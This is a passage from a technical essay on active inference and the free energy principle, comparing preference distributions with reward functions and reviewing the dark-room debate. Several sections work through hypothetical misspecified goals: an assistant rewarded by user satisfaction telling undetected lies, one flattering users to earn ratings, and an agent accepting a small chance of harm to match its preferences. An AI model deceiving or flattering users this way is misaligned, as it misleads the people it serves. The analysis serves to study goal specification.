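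The reward also limits what the agent knows. The game allows 258,552 moves from one state to another, and expert play needs only about 1,000 of them, or 0.4 per cent. The procedure is efficient because it discards most of the rest. But if someone later changed the reward to a different target, the agent might not have a model of how to reach it and might have to learn much of the game again.

### How the form of a preference affects behaviour

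A designer can write down the same goal in different ways. Torresan and colleagues note that the literature has "largely overlooked" how to specify the preference distribution and how this affects inference and learning. In their December 2025 study, they gave agents the same destination in four different forms and compared the results.

The agents moved around a three-by-three grid, starting in the top left corner, and had to reach the bottom right. They could see which square they were on, but they had to learn what their actions did. Each episode had five time steps, which left room for four moves. With four possible moves each time, there are 256 policies. Only the six with two moves right and two moves down, in any order, succeed.

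The agents' preferences differed in how widely they spread probability and in whether they changed over time. A "hard" goal puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a "soft" goal spreads it over several squares according to their distance from the target. Some agents had a separate preference distribution for each time step, which marked out a route of intermediate goals, while the others used the same distribution throughout. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

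| Preferences | How often agents reached the destination | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten agents, in every episode from the eighth on | One |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Most agents, with occasional failures even after episode 17 | Mainly one |
| Soft, without intermediate goals | At least 60% of agents in most episodes | All six |
| Hard, without intermediate goals | At least 60% of agents in most episodes, but slightly less often overall | All six |

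Torresan and colleagues also report that agents without intermediate goals reached the destination 15 per cent of the time with soft goals and 14.2 per cent with hard ones. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps, not of episodes. An agent can reach the destination only on the last of its five time steps, so the maximum is 20 per cent. If so, the agents would have succeeded in about 75 and 71 per cent of episodes. With only ten agents of each kind, the difference between soft and hard goals is too small to mean much.

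Agents with intermediate goals made fewer mistakes than agents without them, but they settled on one route and learned less about what their actions did elsewhere on the grid. The agents without intermediate goals found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, but did not test this.

The agents without intermediate goals improved at first, but their success rate fell sharply and unexpectedly at around episode 50 before recovering. The agents had come to score some policies that could not succeed above those that could, because they had rarely tried the unsuccessful policies and did not know where they led.

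For example, suppose a hard goal gives the destination a probability of 0.992 and each of the other eight squares 0.001. If the agent is certain it will be on a particular one of those eight squares, the risk for that time step is 6.91. If it considers all nine squares equally likely, the risk is 3.94. A successful policy spends three known steps on the way and arrives on the fourth, for a total risk of 20.7. An unfamiliar policy with four completely uncertain steps has a total of 15.8, so it looks better than a route the agent knows will work.

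Ignorance about a policy could improve its score, but other parts of the design limited the damage. Variational free energy penalized unfamiliar policies. The agents also chose each action by pooling the probabilities of many policies, so one badly scored policy rarely decided the outcome. Soft goals reduced the problem too. Trying unfamiliar policies taught the agents where they led, which is useful in a harmless grid. But favoring a plan because the agent knows little about it would be dangerous where mistakes cause serious harm.

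### What a separate place for goals makes easier

Keeping goals in a separate part of the model makes it easier to trace an agent's behaviour to them. Torresan and colleagues could change only the preferences and attribute any difference in behaviour to that change. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues could trace their Pepper agents' bias towards neutral tiles to the way the counts had built up. When they removed accumulated counts, the agents went back to exploring. Such checks are much harder when goals are spread across the weights of a neural network.

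But an agent's preferences alone are not enough to predict what it will do. With the same destination, the agent performed perfectly or failed often depending on whether it had intermediate goals. The aversion to holes had its effect only because the model allowed for a hole in either of two places. In Nguyen and colleagues' robot, a neural network generates the preferences afresh at each moment, so there is no fixed list to read.

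### Writing down a value such as honesty

In a small grid, a designer can set an agent's goal by picking a square. No single state corresponds to honesty, so a designer who wants an assistant to answer questions honestly has to choose which states or observations count as honest, how probable each should be and how far ahead the assistant should look.

The designer must first choose which states the agent's preferences apply to. An assistant can observe whether a user is satisfied, but a false answer may satisfy a user as well as a true one, so a preference for satisfied users would reward undetected lies. The designer could instead define the preference over a hidden state, such as whether the user ends up with a true belief. The assistant's model would then need to represent both the facts and what the user believes, and the preference could be no more accurate than that model. Some researchers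 would have the agent infer what people value instead of relying on the designer to write it down.

The probabilities are also hard to choose, because their effects are not intuitive. Suppose the assistant can either answer or stay silent, and the designer gives silence a preferred probability of 0.1. False answers get a very small probability, and true answers get the rest. As with the earlier guess, ambiguity is zero, so only risk matters. The assistant will answer as long as doing so has a lower risk than silence:

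| Preferred probability of a false answer | The assistant answers unless its chance of being wrong is above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% |

If a designer sets the preferred probability of a false answer at 1 in 1,000, the assistant will still give an answer that has a 40 per cent chance of being false. It stays silent only when that chance exceeds 42 per cent. Risk depends on the logarithm of the preferred probability, so lowering that probability to 1 in a million only reduces the threshold to 20 per cent. With a preferred probability of zero, any answer with the slightest chance of being false would have infinite risk, and the assistant would stay silent unless it was completely certain.

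The planning horizon matters because the harm from a false answer may appear much later. An assistant that looks one step ahead will consider the user's immediate reaction, but not what happens when the user discovers the error a week later. The computation needed to look further ahead grows quickly. With four possible actions at each step, there are 256 policies for four steps and more than a million for ten.

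Intermediate goals could make up for a short horizon, as they did on the grid, but they worked there because the designers knew every square on the way to the destination. Torresan and colleagues recognise that specifying a whole route may not be feasible in more complex environments. For example, a designer cannot write out an honest conversation step by step before knowing what the user will ask.

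## Is a preference distribution different from a reward function?

A preference distribution ranks outcomes just as a reward function does, and a short formula converts either one into the other. Descriptions of active inference nevertheless often present the absence of a reward function as a distinguishing feature. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, states that the approach "does not require an explicit reward function", which is true of how designers specify the agent. An active inference agent can still behave differently from a standard reinforcement learning agent, because it tries to match its preference distribution rather than maximize reward.

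### Converting rewards into preferences and back

Designers commonly use the softmax function to turn a reward function R into a preference distribution:

C(o) = exp( βR(o) ) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(βR(o)) over all outcomes. The positive number β controls how sharply the preferences favour the best outcomes. Taking logarithms reverses the conversion:

βR(o) = ln C(o) + ln Z

Since ln Z is the same for every outcome, it does not affect how an agent ranks policies of equal length. With β set to 1, the log of a preference probability therefore acts as a reward. Here are the original preferences of the assistant that can guess, ask or wait, converted into rewards and shifted so that silence earns zero:

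| Outcome | Preferred probability | Logarithm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.50 | −0.693 | 1.204 |
| Failure | 0.05 | −2.996 | −1.099 |
| Answer "A", answer "B" or silence | 0.15 each | −1.897 | 0 |

A reward maximiser with these numbers expects 0.053 from guessing and zero from asking or waiting, so it guesses. The active inference assistant also guessed, and it scored guessing higher than asking by the same 0.053. The two differ only in how they rank asking and waiting. A reward maximiser that looks one step ahead ranks them equally because it gets no credit for information.

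The conversion matters for the claim that people can inspect an active inference agent's goals. A table of rewards is as easy to read as a table of preferences, and a neural network can obscure the goals in either framework.

### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning has its own method for treating action as inference, called control as inference. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compare it with active inference in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*. Control as inference adds a yes-or-no variable to the model for whether each step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is the exponential of the reward, so its logarithm is the reward itself. Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a valid probability. The agent assumes that it will act optimally and infers which actions would make this true.

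Active inference puts the goal into the agent's prior over observations instead of adding a separate variable for it, so the model predicts preferred outcomes more strongly than the evidence warrants. Millidge and colleagues show that this choice gives the agent its information gain term. A control-as-inference agent lacks this term and explores only by varying its actions at random, but it keeps its model of the world separate from its goals, which active inference mixes together.

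Some versions of the two frameworks coincide. When Millidge and colleagues moved the goal from the prior to the likelihood, the part of the model that links states to observations, they obtained exactly the objective that control as inference uses in a fully observable environment. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, found that one published version of active inference was a form of control as inference. Watson, Imohiosen and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, started from optimal control with partial observations and derived a formulation equivalent to active inference. Whether active inference differs from reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on which versions are being compared.

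### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, proved when an active inference agent will do exactly what a perfect reward maximiser would do. Their results require four conditions:

- The agent already knows the rewards and how its actions change the world.
- It infers hidden states exactly, not approximately.
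- Its preferences are infinitely sharp. As β grows without limit, all the preferred probability ends up on the outcomes with the highest reward.
- It plans over a finite number of steps.

Under these conditions, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward and the agent can observe states directly, it chooses the one that leaves the widest range of future states open.

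But a fixed sequence cannot respond to what the agent observes along the way, so the assistant undervalued asking when it scored only fixed sequences. Da Costa and colleagues found that, for the same reason, the standard active inference agent is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. Sophisticated inference, which plans a response to each possible observation, maximises reward over any finite horizon. Under the four conditions it is the same procedure as backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back to the present. But the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate inference, so the proof does not guarantee its performance in practice.

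*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) describes both active inference and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which an agent reduces the KL divergence between the distribution of what actually happens and a target distribution. If the target is the exponential of the reward, the agent maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its observations, which encourages it to seek out rare observations.

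Hafner and colleagues recover plain reward maximisation by multiplying this target by the probabilities that the agent's own behaviour produces, which cancels the entropy term. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore fits the formula, but with a target that shifts whenever the agent's behaviour changes. A fixed preference distribution keeps the entropy term. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

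### What information is worth to a reward maximiser

A reward maximiser that plans more than one step ahead can have good reason to ask questions. The assistant's stricter preferences, 0.54 for success and 0.01 for failure, correspond to rewards of 1.281 and −2.708. Over two steps, asking and then doing what the user says gives a total reward of 1.281. Guessing first, then using the result to act correctly, gives 0.567 on average. The assistant therefore asks, even though nothing in its reward refers to information.

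*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) uses this idea to compare three agents. A perfect planner accounts for everything it might learn later. A naive planner updates its beliefs as it goes, but plans as if it would never see another observation. The active inference agent plans like the naive one but receives a bonus for information gain. Wei, who works at VERSES Research Lab, concludes that this bonus approximates the benefit the perfect planner gets from accounting for future observations.

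The proof puts an upper limit on how much reward the naive agent and the active inference agent can lose compared with the perfect planner. The limit is lower for active inference, but the improvement shrinks as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards. If each step of delay makes a reward worth 10 per cent less, the bonus lowers the limit by a ninth. If each step makes it worth only 1 per cent less, the bonus lowers the limit by about 1 per cent. Both figures assume that the largest possible reward is 1 and leave out a term that the two agents' limits share. These are worst-case limits, so actual losses could be much smaller.

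The proof also relies on strong assumptions. The designer must set the preferences so that, on average, reward matters more than curiosity, and the information gain must be at least 2 at every step. The assistant's question yields only 0.693, and a gain of 2 requires at least eight possibilities to tell apart. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and points out that in many environments the uncertainty disappears after a few steps, after which the three agents behave almost identically.

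Information gain is an imperfect substitute for usefulness because it measures how much the agent's beliefs change, not whether the change helps. If the assistant thinks the user's favourite colour is equally likely to be red or blue, asking about it yields 0.693 nats, the same as asking what the user meant. Learning the colour has no value to a reward maximiser unless the colour affects the task.

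Wei warns that an active inference agent may be "distracted" in this way, and shows that the sharpness of its preferences controls how much. When a designer converts rewards into preferences with the formula above, the agent in effect maximises

reward + information gain / β

The assistant would give up at most 0.693 units of reward to learn the favourite colour when β is 1, and at most 0.069 when β is 10.

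### How belief and desire can trade places

Wei connects these results to the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A decision rule specifies what to do for each piece of evidence, and it is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. When the number of possible states is finite, every admissible rule is optimal under some prior belief. An observer can therefore assume a reward function and, as long as the agent's choices are admissible under it, find beliefs that make those choices optimal.

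This works because an agent that maximises expected reward multiplies its beliefs by its rewards. Suppose an assistant always checks with the user before deleting a certain kind of file. It might put the odds that the user still needs the file at 1 to 9 and treat a wrong deletion as 18 times as bad as a needless question. Or it might put the odds at 1 to 99 and treat a wrong deletion as 198 times as bad. Either way, the odds times the badness equal 2, and the assistant asks whenever this figure is above 1.

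The two explanations predict the same response to new evidence. If the assistant learns something that makes the user a quarter as likely to need the file, the figure falls to 0.5 in both cases and the assistant deletes the file. An observer could not tell from these decisions whether the assistant rates mistakes as fairly likely or as very bad.

Beliefs and preferences are especially easy to exchange for one another in active inference, which writes both as probabilities in one model. An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour can attribute it to unusual preferences or to unusual expectations. To find out what the agent is trying to do, the observer has to inspect both its beliefs and its preferences in the model.

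The generality of active inference is no reason to expect agents built on it to be safe, because the framework can describe dangerous agents as well as safe ones. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, argue that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit model and preferences. Hafner and colleagues note that their own formula can describe any system whose behaviour has settled down, since one can choose whatever the system does as its target.

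### Matching is not maximising

The conversion between preferences and rewards leaves open what the agent does with the numbers. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish two possibilities. An agent can maximise the average log preference of its outcomes, which is the same as maximising expected reward. Or it can match the distribution of its outcomes to the preferred distribution, by minimising the KL divergence between them. The two objectives differ by the entropy of the predicted outcomes:

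KL( q(o | π) ‖ C(o) ) = − E_q(o | π)[ ln C(o) ] − H(o)

In a numerical example, the preferred distribution had two peaks, one at 1 and one at 4. The maximiser put all its probability in an extremely narrow spike at the highest point. The matcher reproduced both peaks almost perfectly.

People sometimes behave like matchers. If one option wins 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, always choosing the first gives the highest success rate, 90 per cent. Yet people often choose the second about 10 per cent of the time, which lowers their success rate to 82 per cent. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may help when the environment keeps changing.

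Matching is more troubling when the distribution includes an outcome that nobody wants. Suppose a designer gives safe outcomes a preferred probability of 0.99 and harm a preferred probability of 0.01, intending harm to be very rare. One policy is certain to be safe, while another carries a 1 per cent chance of harm and has no added benefit. Each outcome reveals the hidden state that produced it, so ambiguity is zero.

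| Policy | Minus expected log preference | Information gain | G (equal to risk here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly safe | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 1% chance of harm | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The gamble has the lower score because its outcomes match the preferred distribution exactly, so an agent that takes the lowest-scoring policy will choose it. A reward maximiser with the same log preferences uses only the first column of numbers and chooses certain safety. The active inference agent also counts the information it gains by finding out whether the harm occurs, shown in the third column, and this outweighs the extra penalty for the harm.

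No assignment of rewards to the two outcomes would make a reward maximiser strictly prefer this gamble to both certain safety and certain harm, because the gamble's expected reward is an average of the two rewards and so lies between them. The agent here scores the gamble better than either certain outcome because it tries to match the 0.01 probability of harm rather than treating it as an upper limit.

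### When the gamble is attractive

The problem depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If a hidden fault or a chance event decides whether harm occurs, and the agent can see the result, ambiguity is zero and the agent chooses the gamble. If the randomness lies only in the observation, as with a sensor that gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, ambiguity is 0.056. The gamble then scores 0.056, and the agent chooses the safe policy. Gottwald and Braun observe more generally that this kind of agent has to match the desired distribution as long as the average ambiguity is small. They question whether a desired distribution is a good way to express preferences at all.

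The agent does not need an exact match to choose the gamble. In this example it prefers any gamble with a chance of harm below 2.7 per cent to certain safety. For small probabilities, the threshold is always about 2.7 times (e times) the preferred probability of harm:

| Preferred probability of harm | Risk of certain safety | The agent prefers a gamble if its chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
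| 1 in 100 | 0.010 | 2.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.27% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.00027% |

Sharper preferences therefore shrink the problem quickly. Doubling β in the conversion formula squares the odds, so odds of 99 to 1 in favour of safety become 9,801 to 1, and the preferred probability of harm falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. As β increases without limit, matching and maximising become the same. Da Costa and colleagues proved that active inference maximises reward in this limit, so their result does not cover an agent with the moderate preferences used here.

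The effect of a small difference in score also depends on how the agent picks its policy. If it samples from the softmax probabilities, a difference of 0.010 makes it choose the gamble only slightly more than half the time. But the scores add up over a plan. Over 100 steps, the always-safe plan has a total risk of 1.005, while the plan that gambles every time has a risk of zero and is about 2.7 times as probable. If the gambles are independent, the second plan has a 63 per cent probability of causing harm at least once.

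These calculations apply to agents that use expected free energy (G) to select actions. Kenny's alternative uses a divergence that differs from G by an entropy term, so it would need its own analysis.

### Matching as a safeguard

The same behaviour can also be an advantage, and is part of the reasoning behind the claim that an active inference agent's goals can be satisfied. A reward function is usually only a rough measure of what its designer wants. An agent that maximises it will seek the highest score it can reach, and at extreme scores the measure often stops matching the designer's intentions. An agent that matches a distribution has no reason to go beyond the range the designer described.

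Suppose users rate an assistant's answers, and the designer knows that a good assistant gets five stars 60 per cent of the time, four stars 30 per cent and three stars 10 per cent, and uses these figures as the preference distribution. The assistant can either answer honestly, which produces exactly these ratings, or flatter every user and always get five stars. If ambiguity is zero for both policies, honesty has a risk of zero and flattery has a risk of 0.511, so a matching agent is honest. A maximiser of expected log preference flatters, because its score is −0.511 for flattery and −0.898 for honesty.

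But this protection works only if the designer gets the whole distribution right. Because the distribution describes only the ratings, an assistant could also match it by flattering 60 per cent of its users and giving the rest mediocre answers.

The amount of protection depends on β, which Wei describes as setting "the allowed dispersion around the optimal behavior". A low β allows varied behaviour, including harmful behaviour. Raising β rules out more of the harm but makes the agent behave more like a maximiser. A designer could combine a sharp preference against harm with a broad one over ratings, but would have to know in advance which outcomes need which kind of preference.

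### One objective for preferences and curiosity

Supporters of active inference argue that it combines preferences and curiosity more naturally than reinforcement learning does. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning researchers have long added ad hoc bonuses to the reward to make agents explore, and that active inference does not need them. Log preferences, ambiguity and information gain are all logarithms of probabilities, so the agent can add them directly. Goal-seeking and exploration then both come from one objective and one model, which Da Costa and colleagues say makes the agent's behaviour explainable.

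They derive this objective from a description of how agents and their surroundings evolve together. The derivation assumes a "precise agent", whose observations and actions follow with certainty from a sufficiently detailed description of its environment. Wei says it is still an open question whether real environments satisfy this kind of assumption.

To show what the objective does, Da Costa and colleagues describe a T-maze with two moves. One of the top arms pays $1,000 for each step spent there and the other costs $1,000. A cue in the bottom arm shows which is which. The middle, where the agent starts, and the bottom arm pay nothing. They compare three agents:

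| Agent | First move | Total payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | Goes to the cue | $1,000 for certain | $1,000 |
| Reward plus information gain | Goes to the cue or either top arm | $2,000, $1,000 or $0, equally likely | $1,000 |
| Reward only | Picks any location, including staying put | As above if it leaves the middle; $0 on average if it stays | $750 |

Da Costa and colleagues conclude that active inference is sensitive to information and averse to risk, whereas the agent that maximises reward alone is neither. The comparison is not quite fair to reward maximisation, because their reward-only agent considers only the immediate payoff and so is indifferent about its first move. If it planned both moves together, leaving the middle would be worth $1,000 on average, because doing so reveals where the money is, and staying would be worth nothing. The agent would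 then never stay, and its average payoff would match the other two agents'.

The claim about risk aversion also depends on how the designer converts money into preferences. If each log preference equals the payoff plus a constant, going to the cue and going to a top arm have the same expected log preference and provide the same information. G is then equal for both, and the active inference agent has no reason to prefer the cue. It avoids the gamble only if the designer gives a $1,000 loss more weight than a $1,000 gain.

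A reward function can include the same asymmetry. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a reward maximiser would behave exactly like their active inference agent if the designer subtracted $1 for staying in the middle and raised the loss to $1,001. They object that such adjustments are arbitrary, since nothing determines whether the loss should be $1,001 or $1,005, and that rewards are hard to tune in complex environments. But a designer who writes a preference distribution has to make the same kind of choice.

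The designer still has to decide how much curiosity is worth when reward and information share a common unit. The conversion formula gives information a weight of 1/β relative to reward, and β is the designer's choice. A reinforcement learning designer who adds an information bonus sets its weight explicitly. In active inference, the weight depends on how sharp the preferences are, so changing how strongly an agent prefers its goal also changes how curious it is.

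Several reinforcement learning methods combine reward with information in this way. Hafner and colleagues show that their formula covers VIME and Plan2Explore, two methods in which the agent seeks information about its own model of the world. Wei describes a family of problems, introduced in 2010, in which the reward depends directly on how certain the agent's beliefs are. Other methods need no information bonus because the agent's plans account for what it will learn.

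Active inference and reinforcement learning agents can be hard to tell apart by their behaviour. Da Costa and colleagues' paper on reward maximisation cites frozen lake experiments by Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston, which included a reinforcement learning agent that used Thompson sampling. Such an agent randomly draws one plausible model of the world from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. It behaved similarly to the active inference agent when the latter's preferences were defined over outcomes. When the researchers removed the reward signal, both agents chose policies that gained information.

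## Does the free energy principle explain why an agent has the goals it has?

Every goal described so far came from a designer, a reward, an expert or chance events in the agent's history, rather than from the mathematics. On one reading of the free energy principle, an agent has its goals because it persists, and its preferences are its expectations about the kind of life it leads. If that held for machines, someone could work out an AI agent's goals from the fact that it keeps running.

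### The argument from persistence

At its strongest, the argument has five steps:

1. A system that persists keeps returning to a limited range of states. A living fish, for example, is nearly always in water.
2. Those states are therefore probable, so they carry little surprise.
3. The system's own model gives its states these same probabilities, so the system expects to be in them.
4. The system acts to keep its surprise low, which takes it back to the states it expects.
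5. A system that keeps returning to a state prefers that state, so its expectations and its preferences coincide.

The first two steps are close to definitions. In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), Friston calls it a truism that "agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently". But the first step depends on the timescale, since a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly never turns back. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) cites critics who give metamorphosis and the growth of an embryo as examples of one-way changes that the principle handles badly.

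The third step goes from frequencies that an outside observer could record to a model that the system itself has. A ball in a bowl that someone keeps shaking spends most of its time near the bottom and rolls back whenever a shake moves it away. An observer can describe the return as a fall in surprise, but gravity already explains it, and the ball has no model. Williams (2021), in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, argues that proponents equivocate when they present the principle both as a condition that every self-organising system meets and as a guide to how brains work.

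The fifth step fails when something common is also unwelcome. A person with chronic back pain might be in pain on 300 days of the year. At that frequency, a day in pain has a surprise of 0.20 and a day without pain has a surprise of 1.73, yet the person prefers the days without pain. The assistant that learned its preferences by counting outcomes went wrong in the same way when it came to prefer failure as much as success.

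A defender can reply that the relevant expectations are the ones evolution built into the human body, not the frequencies in one person's life. The conclusion then holds, but the goal comes from evolution rather than from the principle. Much of the debate about the principle is about whether this is a problem, and the usual test case is a dark room.

### Why not sit in the dark?

If animals act to minimise surprise, they should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, because almost nothing unexpected happens in one. Friston, Thornton and Clark debate this "dark room problem" in a written dialogue, with Thornton arguing from information theory, Friston from physics and Clark from philosophy.

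Thornton poses a dilemma. If an agent has no interpretation of its senses and only tracks how often each signal occurs, the dark room is its best choice, and the theory makes a false prediction. If the agent can have any interpretation at all, the problem disappears, but the theory seems true by definition.

Friston answers that the signals in a dark room vary little, but an animal whose model predicts a rich environment will still find the darkness surprising and leave. Suppose a surface animal's model gives darkness a probability of 5 per cent, feeding 45 per cent and open ground 50 per cent. A cave animal's model gives darkness 90 per cent and the other two 5 per cent each. Their average surprise then depends on how they live:

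| Animal | Always in the dark | 5% in the dark, 45% feeding, 50% on open ground |
|---|---|---|
| Surface animal | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| Cave animal | 0.11 | 2.85 |

A surface animal should leave the dark, while a cave animal should stay. Friston points out that some species do live in caves. He says a dark-room agent can exist only if it can survive in dark rooms, and adds that "the tautology here is deliberate". He compares it to the tautology in natural selection, where the creatures that survive are the fit ones.

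But the surface animal could lower its average surprise further, to 0.69, by standing on open ground until it starved. Friston answers this kind of difficulty by saying that an animal's model must include wandering from state to state, because evolution shaped it in a changing world. A hungry animal would then expect to go and feed, which solves the problem, but only by adding another expectation to the model.

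Thornton's most useful example for AI concerns four robots that film football matches. All four minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. Each one sees a blob of pink pixels in the corner of its image:

- The first treats pixels as the result of light falling on solid objects. It moves around to sharpen the edge of the blob and crashes into a barrier.
- The second uses the statistics of the image, finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing.
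- The third expects texture. It wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag in a back room.
- The fourth understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Friston replies that only one possible robot would have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a robot designer would select it. Clark objects that comparing the robots' averages requires a task for them and a period to average over, and that the theory specifies neither. Friston says the task is to keep free energy low over time, so the principle prescribes one best agent for each environment. Clark finds this hard to apply to a woodland, where many species live successfully in different ways.

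Clark's objection is even stronger for machines. A designer who wants good footage would judge the robots by their footage, and would scrap one that faced a blank wall even though its surprise might be very low.

### Expectations that do the work of desires

Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*, which drew several replies. Under the principle, hunger need not drive a person out of the room, because hunger is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying with his eyes shut and forecasting his own decline: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". The forecast could be perfectly accurate, so minimising prediction error gives him no reason to get up.

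Sun and Firestone say that the response that succeeds is that people predict their own behaviour. Someone who predicts that they will not linger in dark rooms can make the prediction true by leaving. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such claims are either false or so flexible that they explain nothing. "We dance because we predict that we will not stay still" has the same weakness, since a similar sentence would fit any behaviour.

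Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that living things have "optimistic" predictions. For example, a body keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine, which drives it to search for food. They argue that ordinary explanations are circular too, such as saying that someone gives to charity because they want to be charitable. They say their theory can go further because it describes how people learn goals from habits, parents and peers. Goals can also turn back into beliefs, as when a child who sees herself as a "math whiz" discovers that she is not very good at maths.

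They also claim that the theory is testable. Once a scientist specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations about which states it should be in, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This is a reasonable research programme, but the initial expectations already contain the organism's most basic goals. The theory may predict how an animal that expects to be fed will look for food, but it takes that expectation as given.

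In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone argue that calling a prediction "optimistic" means that it matches what someone wants. An optimistic prediction might be a feast for one person and a day of solitary meditation for an ascetic, because they have different desires. They also add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room. This "Homeostatic Room" would meet every bodily expectation, but most people would still leave.

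Pessimistic predictions are another difficulty for the theory. Someone who predicts they will drink too much on a night out may carry less cash to prevent it. If predictions drove action as the theory describes, this prediction would make them drink more. Likewise, expecting a stock market crash does not make people try to cause one.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, give a different answer to the dark-room problem. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period seeks information, so it will explore even if this temporarily raises its prediction error. They write that the information-seeking terms arise naturally from the mathematics and are not "bolted on ad hoc". But three of the paper's four authors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, had concluded earlier that year that the information term in expected free energy is there by construction. Curiosity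 would also fade once the agent had learned what there was to learn, and it does not determine the agent's goals. Seth and colleagues accept that their approach may not explain in detail why people read poetry, and describe the free energy principle as a framework rather than a testable hypothesis.

Proponents often describe where the expectations come from. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar can be innate and the result of natural selection, while experience shapes other expectations. This is a good explanation of why animals look for water, since animals without the aversion died and the survivors passed it on. But the explanation would be just as good if biologists called the aversion a desire rather than an expectation. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, concludes that the free energy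 principle might avoid the dark room problem only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world.

### Wanting without expecting

Van de Cruys and colleagues say there is "no essential difference" between goals and beliefs. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that scientists still need the distinction. A single prediction cannot simultaneously change to fit the world, as a belief should, and lead the agent to change the world, as a desire should.

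The problem lies in precision, the weight an agent gives to a source of information. If the agent gives a prediction more weight, it must give the evidence against it less. Suppose a body predicts a temperature of 37 degrees while its sensors read 35. If the prediction gets 90 per cent of the weight, the body's estimate is 36.8. The body can close the gap of 1.8 degrees between estimate and sensors by warming up, but it badly misjudges how cold it is. If the prediction gets 10 per cent, the estimate is 35.2, which is nearly right, but the gap that would drive action is only 0.2 degrees.

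Yon and colleagues point out that people track where their hand is while reaching for a mug, and correct the movement if something knocks it off course. People with addictions can also feel compelled to take a drug they expect not to enjoy. Both cases are easier to explain if the brain has separate representations of what is likely and what it is trying to achieve.

In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reply that the objection confuses two kinds of model. Models of movement may have nothing that corresponds to a desire, but in models of decision-making, the preference distribution represents what the agent wants and how strongly. Their simulated agent can leave a dark room for different reasons, such as to gain information or a reward.

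They are right about the agents that engineers build, which can expect an outcome without preferring it. The assistant that can guess, ask or wait believes that a guess will fail half the time, but its stricter preferences give failure a probability of 1 per cent. The first number comes from its beliefs about the user and the second from C, the preference distribution.

However, this reply undermines the argument from persistence. If the preference distribution is separate from the agent's forecast of what will happen, nobody can derive the preferences from the forecast, even if both are called "predictions". Yon and colleagues had suggested that models with separate predictions about the world and about actions might restore the distinction, but warned that the theory would then only partially unify the mind.

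More recent work has not settled the dispute. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) use the term "first priors" for predictions that take priority over others and so function as desires. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) argues that the split between belief and desire is unnecessary and defines desire as a kind of inference that starts from the agent's emotional state.

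### Disputes over the mathematics

The third step of the argument, from persistence to a model, is a mathematical claim as well as a philosophical one. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, checked the derivation that Friston published in 2013. It divides the world into external states ψ, sensory states s, active states a and internal states λ, and uses this free energy:

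F(s, a, λ) = −ln p\*(s, a, λ) + KL( q(ψ | λ) ‖ p\*(ψ | s, a, λ) )

Here p\* is the long-run distribution of the whole system's states. Free energy is still surprise plus the divergence of a belief q from the exact Bayesian answer, but the surprise is now that of the sensory, active and internal states together. The internal states encode q.

Friston first shows that the internal and active states tend to move down the gradient of the first term. He then claims that there is always some belief q for which the same movement also lowers F. Biehl and colleagues found a counterexample to this claim. They also found that, even if such a q existed, the movement would imply only that the second term, the divergence, stays constant as the internal and active states change, not that the belief is correct. If the divergence stayed at 2, for example, the states would move just as they would if it were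 zero, but the belief would always be wrong.

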